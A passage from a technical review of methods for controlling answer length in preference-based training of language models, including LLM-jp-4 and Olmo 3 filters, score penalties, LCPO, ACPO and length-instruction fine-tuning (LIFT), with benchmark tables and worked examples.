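Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, instead limited the ratio between the lengths of the two answers when training two open Japanese models that reason before they answer. For each prompt, they sampled four answers and had another open model, gpt-oss-120b, score them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They kept a prompt only if its best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They then dropped the pair if one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left about 155,000 pairs for the 8B model and 144,000 for the 32B model, including some safety data with its own scoring scale.

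Both filters would drop the pair of A and D, which differ by 230 tokens and have a length ratio of 1.9. The two rules set the same limit only when the shorter answer has 200 tokens. If it has 40, the ratio rule allows the other answer 60 tokens and the difference rule allows 140. If it has 1,000, the limits are 1,500 and 1,100. The difference rule probably suits ordinary DPO better, because ordinary DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so 500 extra tokens can distort the reward gap a lot even when the length ratio is modest. The ratio rule, however, ensures that neither answer contains more than 60% of the tokens in a pair.

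LLM-jp-4's filter measures only the final answers, but the loss sums over the whole response, including the reasoning. Two final answers of 200 tokens would pass even if the model had written 500 tokens of reasoning before one and 2,000 before the other. The filter can therefore keep the model from padding its final answers, but it does little to limit the length of its reasoning. The LLM-jp-4 team did not test the filter separately, so the benchmark scores of the finished models don't show whether it helped.

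Filtering after choosing the pair also wastes prompts. In the example, B and D differ by only 50 tokens and 4 points, so they would satisfy both teams' rules. But a team that first picks the best and worst answers and then applies the filter loses the prompt. It would do better to choose the pair with the largest score gap among those close enough in length.

### Olmo 3 with and without the filter

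Ettinger and colleagues made datasets with several cutoffs, trained models on each, and picked the best model at each length. They chose the final model by weighing benchmark scores against length and by reading its answers, a step they call a "vibe test".

Length control made the model's answers much shorter. It also lowered scores after DPO on benchmarks where longer answers help, particularly MATH and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. The team accepted the lower scores because people in its informal tests almost always preferred the model with shorter answers.

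The loss in mathematics is surprising because the filter left the mathematics pairs unchanged. A model that learns from chat data to be brief apparently also becomes brief when it solves problems. Exempting the mathematics pairs from the filter therefore isn't enough to prevent a loss, although filtering them too might have made the loss larger.

The result reversed after the next stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and chat. The models that started from length-controlled DPO had lower scores at first but finished ahead of those that started from uncorrected DPO. They also improved more steadily on most benchmarks, while the uncorrected models tended to show signs of instability or decline earlier.

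Ettinger and colleagues suggest a reason for the 7B model's result. Its reinforcement learning allowed at most 8,000 tokens per answer, and a model that uses fewer tokens per step can fit more steps into that limit. This is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture. If they are right, repeating the comparison with a much higher limit should shrink the advantage.

They describe the comparison in general terms, so it is hard to say how large the initial loss or the later gain was. The scores of the released models do give some sense of scale:

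| Released model | Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
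| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO on filtered data still improved mathematics scores a great deal, though by less than it would have without the filter. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores by more than the filter could plausibly have lowered them. The trade-off is less attractive for a team that stops after DPO, because its model would keep the lower scores.

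### What a filter throws away

Filtering leaves fewer pairs to train on, but this may not matter much. In Olmo 3's experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles levelled off or fell beyond about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, though AIME scores were still rising at that point. A team with several hundred thousand pairs can probably discard many of them without much harm, but a team with only 5,000 human comparisons may not be able to.

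Which pairs the filter removes matters more. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO works best when the chosen answer is much better than the rejected one. Their first update to their judged data used stronger models to write the answers, but the average benchmark score did not improve (55.4, against 55.5 with the old data), apparently because even the rejected answers were good. Adding answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. But a much worse answer is often much shorter too, particularly when a tiny model wrote it. A strict limit on the difference in length therefore removes many of these pairs and keeps more of the pairs whose answers are similar in quality.

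The filter also removes pairs from questions that need long answers. If a teacher asks for a full lesson plan and the weak model writes three lines, the weak answer is bad largely because it is so short. The filter drops this pair and keeps pairs in which both models wrote a full plan or both wrote a few lines. The training data then contains few examples of answers rejected for being too short. A cutoff that depends on the type of request would help, and Olmo 3's exemption for reasoning tasks is a crude version of this.

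### Why equal averages are not enough

Limiting the length difference within pairs doesn't balance how often the longer answer wins. If it wins in 70% of all pairs, it may still win in 70% of the pairs that differ by less than 100 tokens. Keeping only small differences should help, but they can still add up. Ordinary DPO roughly doubled the length of the model's answers on Anthropic's dialogues, even though the chosen answers were only 4 tokens longer than the rejected ones on average.

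An obvious next step is to select pairs so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. This also leaves a bias, as a small dataset of 100 pairs shows:

| Number of pairs | Chosen length | Rejected length |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 150 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 300 |
| Average | 140 | 140 |

The averages are equal, but the longer answer wins 80% of the time. Whether the model learns to write more depends on how it represents length. Suppose part of its reward is $c\,f(|y|)$, where $f$ is some function of length and $c$ is a coefficient that starts at zero. At the start of training, each pair has a weight of one half, and DPO pushes $c$ in proportion to

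$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(|y_w|) - f(|y_l|)\big].$$

If $f$ is the number of tokens, this is half the difference between the averages, which is zero. If $f$ is the logarithm of length, the expectation is $0.8\log 1.5 - 0.2\log 3$, or about 0.10, so training still rewards longer answers. If $f$ only indicates whether an answer has more than 120 tokens, the expectation is 0.6, because 80% of the chosen answers do and only 20% of the rejected ones do. A language model is more likely to learn habits such as adding another heading or a closing summary than to count tokens, so equal averages give only partial protection.

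A stricter method matches pairs with opposite lengths. For every pair with a 300-token chosen answer and a 200-token rejected answer, the dataset contains another with those lengths reversed. The chosen and rejected answers then have exactly the same distribution of lengths, so the expectation is zero for every $f$. This method discards more data. If the longer answer is chosen in 70% of pairs, at most 60% of the pairs can stay, and fewer if the lengths don't match up well.

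Even then, long answers may win on requests for advice while short ones win on factual questions. A model can learn that pattern because the prompt is part of its input. This would often be good, since people probably do want longer answers to some questions, but the pattern could also come from a judge who likes padding in one kind of answer but not another.

### Subtracting length from the score

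Instead of discarding data, a team can change the ranking. Kim and colleagues describe a simple version, which they credit to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe for iterative DPO. It subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward model's score before choosing the pair:

$$r_{\text{penalty}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha|y|.$$

With a suitable alpha, the four answers from the example change places:

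| Alpha | A | B | C | D | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | A beats D |
| 0.008 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 2.0 | B beats D |
| 0.03 | −5.4 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −3.5 | C beats A |

A penalty of 0.008 has the intended effect. The chosen answer is a good one that is 180 tokens shorter than the best, and the rejected answer is still D, which has the wrong facts. At 0.03 the judge's favourite becomes the rejected answer, and training pushes the model away from it. D is no longer in the pair, so the model no longer learns anything from this prompt about getting the facts right.

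The formula is the same as in R-DPO's objective, but it works differently in training. R-DPO reweights the pairs, whereas a score penalty changes which answers form them. With only two answers, the penalty has an effect only if it reverses the order, which happens when the higher-scoring answer is longer and

$$\alpha\,(|y_1| - |y_2|) > r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

If A and D were the only answers, an alpha of 0.02 would subtract 4.6 points from A's lead of 5. A would still win, and ordinary DPO would train on the pair just as it would without the penalty. Raising alpha to 0.022 would reverse the pair and teach the model to prefer wrong facts. The penalty works more smoothly with many samples per prompt, because they are more likely to include a good answer that is slightly shorter than the best one.

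The right alpha also depends on the reward model, because reward models may use different scales, such as 1 to 10 or −1 to 1. A team can check the effect before training by counting how often the longer answer wins at each value of alpha. The penalty is too weak if that share hardly changes, and too strong if short answers win nearly every time, because the answers are then being ranked by length.

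*RLHF Workflow* reports that the penalty shortened answers and improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and results on some academic benchmarks. The model did worse on the difficult prompts of Chat-Arena-Hard. Judges there may also favour long answers, so some of the decline could be due to length alone, but some difficult prompts probably did need the extra text.

Kim and colleagues got much less from the same method. The iterative DPO experiment in which they tested R-DPO also covered the score penalty and their own method, Preference Feature Preservation (PFP), with two sampled answers per prompt:

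| Method | LC win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 13.13 | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| With score penalty | 12.19 | 1,689 | 6.60 |
| With R-DPO | 13.07 | 1,613 | 6.80 |
| PFP | 15.24 | 1,187 | 6.88 |

The score penalty shortened the answers by only 1%, compared with 6% for R-DPO, probably because it reversed few pairs. Kim and colleagues had tried alpha at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 for one round, and the average lengths were 1,414, 1,406 and 1,433 characters, against 1,418 without a penalty. They picked 0.001 because it gave the shortest answers, but the lengths are too similar to justify the choice. The experiment shows that a score penalty can easily have practically no effect. It doesn't show that R-DPO is better than a score penalty that actually changes the pairs, and the doubts about their R-DPO formula apply here too.

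PFP shortened answers without a length rule. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o infer which features, such as clarity, conciseness or depth, each human choice in the original data depended on. They trained a classifier to assign these features to new prompts, adjusted the assignments so that each feature stayed as common as in the human data, and added the assigned features to the model's system prompt. The method is meant to stop one popular feature, such as depth, from becoming too common after several rounds of training.

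The comparison in the table exaggerates PFP's advantage because the methods differed in other ways. PFP used a beta of 0.1, while the iterative DPO runs used 0.01, and it judged new pairs by the model's own implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. A better comparison is with SPA, the method PFP builds on, which used the same beta and judged pairs the same way. SPA's answers averaged 2,412 characters, twice as long as PFP's, and its LC win rate was 14.23%. Over three evaluations with different random seeds, the LC win rate averaged 14.6% for PFP and 13.2% for SPA. So PFP seems to prevent most of the growth in length, with a small gain in quality.

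### Taking the shortest of the near-best answers

A ranking can also account for length without a per-token penalty. The team sets a tolerance, finds every answer whose score is within that tolerance of the best, and chooses the shortest. In the example, A and B qualify with a tolerance of 1 point, and the team chooses B because it is shorter. With a tolerance of 2 points, C also qualifies, and the team chooses it because it is the shortest of the three.

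This rule limits how much quality the team gives up. The chosen answer can never score below the best one by more than the tolerance, whereas a score penalty can promote a poor answer if it is short enough. The rule also can't reject the better answer in a pair, as long as the rejected answer scores well below the tolerance band. However, it ignores how much length it saves, so it would give up a full point whether that saved 5 tokens or 500.

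The safest first step is to choose the shortest of the answers tied for the top score, which would shorten the chosen answers without lowering their scores. Judges that give whole-number scores produce many ties, and the LLM-jp-4 team broke them at random. If the judge is biased towards length, though, concise answers will often score a point lower, and a tolerance of zero, which allows only exact ties, will miss them.

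### Letting the shortest correct answer win

In mathematics, a program can check whether the final answer is right, so all correct solutions can count as equally good. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* to shorten the output of reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Their method, Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO), uses pairs deliberately biased towards short answers.

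One study sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics question and kept only the questions that the model solved all 16 times. For each of these, the shortest solution became the chosen answer and the longest became the rejected one. The study tested this method on two small DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5B and 7B parameters. About 22,000 sampled solutions gave some 800 training pairs, and training took 50 steps.

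The example question would not qualify, because D is factually wrong. If D had also been right, the method would have made C the chosen answer and A the rejected one, the opposite of what the judge's scores suggest. The method makes sense only if the extra 290 tokens in A have no value. That is a reasonable assumption for a mathematics solution whose reader wants only the right result, but not for a chat answer in which the extra text explains something.

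Hong and colleagues chose easy questions because they think reasoning models overestimate how hard such questions are. On their problem set, the shorter solutions were over 90% correct and averaged about 2,200 tokens, compared with 7,000 across all solutions. The longest solutions were less accurate, but the researchers don't attribute this to length, because a model also writes more when it has difficulty with a problem.

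They replaced the DPO loss as well as changing the pairs. LCPO starts from the average probability of an answer's tokens,

$$p_\theta(y|x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\Big),$$

and uses its log-odds as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big).$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the averages for the chosen and rejected answers. The paper prints the loss without the leading minus sign, which is needed because training minimises the loss. The average is a geometric mean, so having more tokens doesn't in itself raise or lower an answer's reward, and the preference for short answers comes entirely from the training pairs.

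The log-odds come from treating ordinary imitation as a comparison. The loss for imitating a good answer, averaged over its tokens, is $-\log p_\theta$. Since $\sigma(\log\frac{p}{1-p}) = p$, this equals a Bradley-Terry loss in which the good answer's reward is its log-odds and is compared with a reward of zero. LCPO replaces the zero with the rejected answer's log-odds. To lower the loss, the model therefore has to raise the log-odds of the short, preferred solution relative to those of the long, rejected one, and making both more likely isn't enough.

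LCPO has no reference model and no beta. Its use of log-odds partly replaces beta by scaling the reward, because a small change in the average log-probability changes the log-odds by $1/(1-p)$ times as much, where $p$ is the average token probability. If $p$ is 0.80 for the chosen answer and 0.75 for the rejected one, their average log-probabilities differ by only 0.06, but their log-odds differ by 0.29. Reasoning models usually give high probabilities to their own tokens, so the factor is large, which helps explain how the method can work in 50 steps. However, without a reference model, the loss does not keep the model close to its starting point, so the method relies on the short training run to do that.

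Training several methods on the same pairs shows how much of the effect comes from the data. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 4,223 | 91.8 | 1,677 |
| Imitating the short solutions | 91.0 | 3,844 | 89.4 | 805 |
| SimPO | 91.8 | 3,750 | 92.9 | 1,687 |
| DPO | 92.0 | 2,823 | 92.8 | 1,059 |
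| LCPO | 91.4 | 2,033 | 93.0 | 796 |

Ordinary DPO cut output length by a third or more on both benchmarks with no clear loss of accuracy, and LCPO cut it by about half. So most of the reduction comes from the choice of training pairs, and LCPO's new loss shortens outputs further in the same short training run. Hong and colleagues note that DPO depends heavily on its settings, so a different beta or a longer run might close some of the gap.

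DPO worked here, although it badly damaged Tulu2-13B when every chosen answer was shorter. That experiment used 27,000 pairs, while this one used 800 that the model had written itself. Nobody has tested which difference matters, so a much longer run on LCPO's pairs may not be as harmless.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, LCPO shortened the 7B model's output by 54% on average:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
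|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.8 | 93.0 | 1,677 | 796 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 91.4 | 4,223 | 2,033 |
| Minerva-Math | 36.8 | 39.0 | 5,926 | 2,079 |
| AMC23 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 6,966 | 3,108 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.8 | 56.1 | 8,789 | 4,222 |
| AIME24 | 51.5 | 48.8 | 13,411 | 6,892 |

Accuracy fell by a third of a point on average. The largest drop was on AIME24, which has the longest solutions and is where one would expect shorter output to hurt accuracy. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop could be due to chance, and the 1.5B model's score on it rose slightly after training, from 29.2% to 29.6%. That model's output shrank by 57% on average, with no overall loss of accuracy.

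The model also still wrote more for harder problems. After training, the length of its MATH-500 solutions rose steadily with difficulty, whereas before training it wrote longer solutions for the easiest level than for the next two. Its output became shorter in other subjects as well. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the 7B model's output fell from 9,237 tokens to 4,301, and its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.5%, a difference of only seven questions.

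Hong and colleagues also tried training pairs built from questions that the model always got wrong. Both answers in every pair were wrong, but training still cut the output on MATH-500 by 26%, and accuracy stayed at 92.0%. In so short a run, the model seems to learn to be brief without learning much from the content of the solutions, so their correctness matters less than one might expect. Choosing easy questions helped mainly because their shortest solutions were much shorter, about 2,200 tokens compared with 3,700.

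### Mixed results for factual answers

Factual writing is a harder test because an answer can become more accurate by leaving things out. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs without a judge. Its method, ACPO, samples 30 answers to a question, splits them into sentences, and groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains a point for each sentence that has a match in the other answers and loses a point for each that doesn't, on the assumption that accurate statements recur across samples more often than invented ones. The highest-scoring answer is chosen and the lowest-scoring is rejected.

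This score has a length bias that depends on the model. It favours longer answers when most of a model's sentences have a match, because each extra sentence then tends to raise the score, and shorter answers when most have no match. Llama-3-8B's chosen answers were a little longer than its rejected ones (478 against 457 on average), while those of Phi-3-mini, a less consistent model, were a little shorter (307 against 327).

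Chen and colleagues tested whether balancing the lengths would help. They first widened the selection to the five best and five worst answers, and then replaced two of the five worst with answers picked for their length, so as to offset the bias. They measured the share of claims that were correct and the number of claims per answer, on two sets of questions:

| Model and test | Correct claims (%), unbalanced | Correct claims (%), balanced | Claims per answer, unbalanced | Claims per answer, balanced |
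|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, LongFact | 79.6 | 81.4 | 150.6 | 127.8 |
| Llama-3, BioGen | 57.3 | 59.7 | 83.2 | 68.0 |
| Phi-3, LongFact | 85.1 | 84.9 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Phi-3, BioGen | 49.4 | 50.6 | 64.3 | 67.1 |

Balancing the pairs by length changed the answers as expected. Llama-3 made 15 to 18% fewer claims, even though its chosen answers had been only 4% longer than the rejected ones in the unbalanced data. Phi-3, whose chosen answers had been slightly shorter than the rejected ones, made a few more claims.

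Whether this is an improvement depends on what the reader wants. Multiplying the two measures gives a rough count of correct claims per answer. For Llama-3, this count fell from about 120 to 104 on LongFact and from 48 to 41 on BioGen, so its answers were more reliable but less informative. For Phi-3, the count rose slightly on both. Balancing increased the total number of claims only for Phi-3, though Chen and colleagues report the increase without that qualification.

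The original method, which uses only the single best and worst answers, scored higher than the balanced version for Llama-3 on LongFact (82.1%) and for Phi-3 on BioGen (51.8%), and lower in the other two cases. A large difference in quality between the two answers can evidently help as much as equal lengths.

They also tested the simplest version of the LCPO idea on Phi-3, with the shortest sampled answer as the winner and a random one as the loser. On BioGen, the model's answers shrank from 88 claims to 11, but the share of correct claims barely rose, from 41.7% to 42.8%. Always choosing the longest answer as the winner gave 98 claims, of which 41.3% were correct. Preferring short answers worked for mathematics because a short solution could still reach the right result, but on BioGen it removed true and false claims in about equal proportion.

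## Training on instructions that state a word limit

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues argue that many requests have no correct length without context. For example, a good answer to "Give me information about Coco Gauff", the tennis player, could take two sentences, several paragraphs or several pages. They therefore object both to length penalties and to balancing the preference pairs by length.

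Length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT) adds word limits to the prompts in the training data and leaves the loss unchanged. It is called LIFT-DPO when the training uses DPO.

The argument is convincing for open-ended requests but less so for padding. Someone who asks for the largest planet in the solar system doesn't need bullet points on its mass and diameter, whatever device they are using. A stated limit is a workaround for such padding, because the answer would be too long in every context.

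### Two new pairs from each old one

LIFT starts from ordinary preference pairs and drops those whose answers differ by fewer than 10 words. It turns each remaining pair into two new ones, whose prompts begin by telling the model to answer in a given number of words or less. In the first new pair, the limit is the length of the longer answer plus 10 words, so both answers satisfy it. In the second, LIFT picks a limit at random between the two lengths, so the longer answer exceeds it and is labelled as the rejected one.

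| Original pair | Limit in the new prompt | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen 180 words, rejected 120 | 190 | The 180-word answer, as before |
| Chosen 180 words, rejected 120 | 150 (random, from 120 to 180) | The 120-word answer, reversed |
| Chosen 90 words, rejected 140 | 150 | The 90-word answer, as before |
| Chosen 90 words, rejected 140 | 115 (random, from 90 to 140) | The 90-word answer, as before |

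A word limit reverses the preference order only when the chosen answer is the longer one and exceeds the limit. A shorter chosen answer stays preferred because it was already the better answer, and a tight limit also favours it.

The randomly drawn limit can equal the longer answer's length. In the first pair, a limit of 180 would make the 180-word answer lose even though it meets the limit. With whole-number limits, this happens in one draw out of 61 for this pair, and in one out of 11 when the answers are only 10 words apart, so it adds a little noise.

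Yuan and colleagues applied the rule to 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They dropped 223 pairs. The chosen answer was longer in 1,894 of the remaining pairs and shorter in 1,083, which gives 5,954 new pairs, 1,894 of them reversed. The 2024 preprint and the version published at the EMNLP conference in 2025 both give the number of reversed pairs as 1,083, but that is the number of pairs with a shorter chosen answer, and the rule never reverses those. This is probably a slip in the text, since the other counts all fit the rule.

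### What the model can learn from the doubled pairs

Training uses the old and new pairs together, so the pair with 180 and 120 words appears three times. The long answer wins when there is no limit and when the limit is 190, and the short one wins when the limit is 150. The last two prompts differ only in a number. Let $f(y)$ be any feature of an answer, such as its length or its accuracy. At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half, so these two pairs push on the feature by

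$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(y_w) - f(y_l)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(y_l) - f(y_w)\big] = 0.$$

A general preference for long or short answers therefore gives no net benefit across the two pairs. To get both right, the model has to use the word limit in the prompt.

The construction also shifts the length preference that the model learns independently of the stated limit. When the original winner is the longer answer, it wins twice and loses once, which leaves a net count of one for the longer answer. When the original winner is the shorter answer, it wins all three times. The original data had 1,894 pairs favouring the longer answer and 1,083 favouring the shorter one. After the construction, the net counts are 1,894 for longer answers and 3,249 for shorter ones. LIFT thus includes a length correction somewhat like R-DPO's, although it doesn't reliably shorten answers to prompts without a limit.

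The reversed pairs are risky because they train the model towards an answer that people liked less. This probably did little harm with OpenAssistant, where the rejected answer was the one people had ranked second. It could do much more harm with data like Olmo 3's, where a tiny model wrote many of the rejected answers. The model would then be trained to treat a bad answer as right as long as it is short enough. A team with such data could look for a second good answer to use in the reversed pairs.

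### Benchmarks with a limit in every prompt

To test both whether models keep to a length limit and how good their answers are, Yuan and colleagues added limits to two existing benchmarks and called the results AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI, for "length-instructed". For each AlpacaEval prompt, they took the shortest of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large had given without a limit. They used its word count as the limit and the answer as the baseline for comparison. They excluded three of the 805 prompts that already stated a length, leaving 802. MT-Bench-LI has 240 prompts, made by combining the opening question of each of MT-Bench's 80 conversations with three limits.

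An answer over the word limit automatically loses to the answer it is compared with, which is always within the limit. Yuan and colleagues treat the limit as a hard requirement, so an answer that breaks it fails however good it is. The automatic loss is also necessary because the GPT-4 judge is given only the original prompt, which doesn't include the limit, and would tend to prefer the longer answer.

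Because the limit equals the opponent's length, no model can win by writing more than its opponent. Length can still matter below the limit, since a judge biased towards long answers will favour a model that uses all the available words over one that stops halfway. Length instructions leave little room for gaming the score, though Yuan and colleagues go a bit too far in saying that they remove any potential for it.

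An answer over the limit loses automatically, so a model's win rate can't exceed the share of its answers within the limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of AlpacaEval-LI prompts and won 29.2% of all comparisons, although it won about 58% of those in which it stayed within the limit. Llama 3 70B Instruct, a weaker model by most measures, exceeded the limit on 10.2% of prompts and had the highest win rate of the models tested, 38.5%.

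### LIFT-DPO, ordinary DPO and R-DPO under stated limits

The same calculation is useful for the trained models. In this table of results on AlpacaEval-LI, the fourth column divides the win rate by the share of answers within the limit:

| Model and training | Violation rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate when within the limit (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base, DPO | 65.8 | 4.6 | 13.5 | 216 |
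| Llama 2 70B Base, R-DPO, alpha 0.01 | 63.8 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 217 |
| Llama 2 70B Base, R-DPO, alpha 0.1 | 45.0 | 7.7 | 14.0 | 178 |
| Llama 2 70B Base, LIFT-DPO | 7.1 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 151 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, no further training | 28.2 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 162 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 135 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, LIFT-DPO | 2.7 | 14.2 | 14.6 | 140 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, DPO | 58.1 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 202 |
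| Llama 3 8B Base, LIFT-DPO | 6.1 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 153 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, no further training | 7.0 | 22.5 | 24.2 | 145 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 7.1 | 25.1 | 27.0 | 143 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, LIFT-DPO | 3.1 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 161 |

LIFT-DPO tripled the win rate of the Llama 2 base model, from 4.6% to 13.6%, but nearly all of the gain came from obeying the limit. Among answers within the limit, it won 14.6% of comparisons, against 13.5% for ordinary DPO. The pattern was even clearer for the Llama 3 base model. Win rates within the limit are only a rough guide, because each model obeyed on a different set of prompts, but they suggest that LIFT-DPO taught the models to obey without making their answers worse, as its designers intended.

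R-DPO reduced violations only by making answers shorter in general. With alpha at 0.1, its answers averaged 178 words when the prompt stated a limit and 187 when it didn't, so the limit had little effect. Ordinary DPO averaged 216 words with a limit and 211 without, while LIFT-DPO averaged 151 with a limit and 220 without. With alpha at 0.01, R-DPO was almost the same as ordinary DPO here, and it won even less often on MT-Bench-LI (2.1% against 5.0%).

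The comparison is somewhat unfair to R-DPO, because its training data had no examples of word limits, while LIFT-DPO's had thousands, worded exactly as in the test. It does show that a general length penalty doesn't teach a model to follow length instructions, which matters to developers who want answers of different lengths for different users.

Llama 3 8B Instruct already obeyed most limits, so LIFT-DPO had less room to improve it. On AlpacaEval-LI, LIFT-DPO's win rate was half a point above ordinary DPO's. On MT-Bench-LI, the violation rate fell from 21.3% with DPO to 10.8%, and the win rate rose from 20.0% to 26.3%, though chance could explain a win-rate difference of that size on 240 prompts. The LIFT-DPO model also wrote more words than the DPO model under the same limits, 161 against 143, while breaking fewer of them. It seems to have learned to use more of the allowed length. The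 training data may encourage this, because in pairs where a long preferred response remains preferred, that response is always exactly 10 words under the limit.

### Limits cut to a tenth

Yuan and colleagues then tightened the limits by multiplying each one by a factor between 0.9 and 0.1. At a factor of 0.1, the DPO version of the Llama 2 base model broke almost every limit, and R-DPO showed a similar trend. LIFT-DPO broke fewer than 10% of the limits at every factor on AlpacaEval-LI and fewer than 20% on MT-Bench-LI. Most of the limits in its training data were between 50 and 300 words, and nearly all the limits at a factor of 0.1 were under 50, so the model had generalised beyond the lengths in its training data.

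A low violation rate doesn't show that such short answers are useful, since a one-word answer satisfies every limit. In one sample, LIFT-DPO's Llama 3 Instruct model was asked for help with handwriting and gave tips in 70 words when the limit was 80, but when the limit was 20 it used 12 words to say it would be happy to help, without giving any tips.

The same problem affects a test on GSM8K. The limits ranged from 0.9 to 0.1 times the length of the reference solution, and LIFT-DPO's Llama 3 Instruct model never exceeded them. The paper reports no accuracy for this test. For a 60-word reference solution, the strictest limit would be six words, which is enough for the answer but not for the working that usually helps a model reach it.

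Supervised fine-tuning alone did not teach the models to follow word limits. After fine-tuning on the winning answers, with the limits in the prompts, the Llama 2 base model still broke 46.7% of the limits and the chat model 50.5%, up from 28.2% for the chat model before any of this training. DPO then reduced the rates to 7.1% for the base model and 2.7% for the chat model. Fine-tuning probably fell short because every example answer keeps to its limit, so the model never learns what breaking the limit looks like.

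### Other wordings, minimum lengths and no limit at all

LIFT uses a single sentence to state its limits. To see whether obedience carried over to other wordings, Yuan and colleagues used IFEval, which has 22 prompts with a maximum number of words and 22 with a maximum number of sentences:

| Model and training | Broke the word limit (%) | Broke the sentence limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base, DPO | 63.6 | 48.5 |
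| Llama 3 8B Base, LIFT-DPO | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 31.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, LIFT-DPO | 25.8 | 9.1 |

The base model clearly learned something that transfers, even to limits counted in sentences, which LIFT doesn't include. The Instruct model's result is less impressive, since it broke 3.1% of the limits worded as in training and about a quarter of those worded differently. With 22 prompts the figures are rough, and IFEval's limits may also be harder, but training on one sentence pattern is probably too narrow. Varying the wording would take almost no extra work.

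The preprint covered only maximum lengths. The published version adds prompts that ask for at least a given number of words. After ordinary DPO, Llama 3 Instruct broke 19.8% of these minimums on AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 3.2% after LIFT-DPO. On IFEval's 36 minimum-length prompts, the rate fell from 30.6% to 19.4%. The rule for building pairs is reversed for minimums. In the pair with a chosen answer of 90 words and a rejected one of 140, a minimum of 115 would swap the two, because only the longer answer meets it. Yuan and colleagues did not test ranges such as 100 to 300 words.

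The method's larger weakness is with prompts that state no limit, as most don't. The original pairs stay in the training data, so the model still learns whatever length bias they contain. Without a limit, LIFT-DPO's Llama 3 Instruct model wrote 285 words on average, not much less than the 308 of ordinary DPO. A developer can put a limit in the system prompt, but then has to pick a number for every question in advance. This is an improvement, because the developer knows more about the readers, but it does not solve the problem of finding the right length. The choice of number also affects benchmark scores, including the LC win rate.

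### Changing the limit so that an answer fits

LIFT keeps two answers and changes which one wins. Two later methods focus more on how the prompt changes. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) deals with prompts with several requirements, where even the better answer usually fails some of them. If one answer meets requirements A to D and the other meets D, E and F, choosing the first as the winner could teach the model that E and F are undesirable. The method therefore replaces E and F in the prompt with their opposites, so that the first answer meets every requirement. For example, if an answer exceeds a maximum of 200 words, the method can change the requirement to a minimum of 200. This removes the need to find a perfect answer and widens the gap between the winner and the loser.

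*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) changes a numerical requirement so that at least one answer meets the original but fails the new version. Its rules exclude changes where every answer that meets one requirement also meets the other, so "less than 10" may become "at least 7", but "exactly 3" may not become "at least 2".

LIFT sets only maximum lengths, so a model that always wrote very little would never break a limit. An answer under 150 words, for example, is also under 190. Only the quality preference at the looser limit discourages very short answers. Adding minimum lengths to the training data would be a simple way to make overly short answers lose as well.

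### Exact lengths are much harder than limits

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *LIFEBENCH*, compared three kinds of length instruction across 26 models in 2025: equal to, at most and at least a given length, from 16 to 8,192 words. Their score for exact lengths depends on the relative error $d$, which is the actual length minus the target, divided by the target:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

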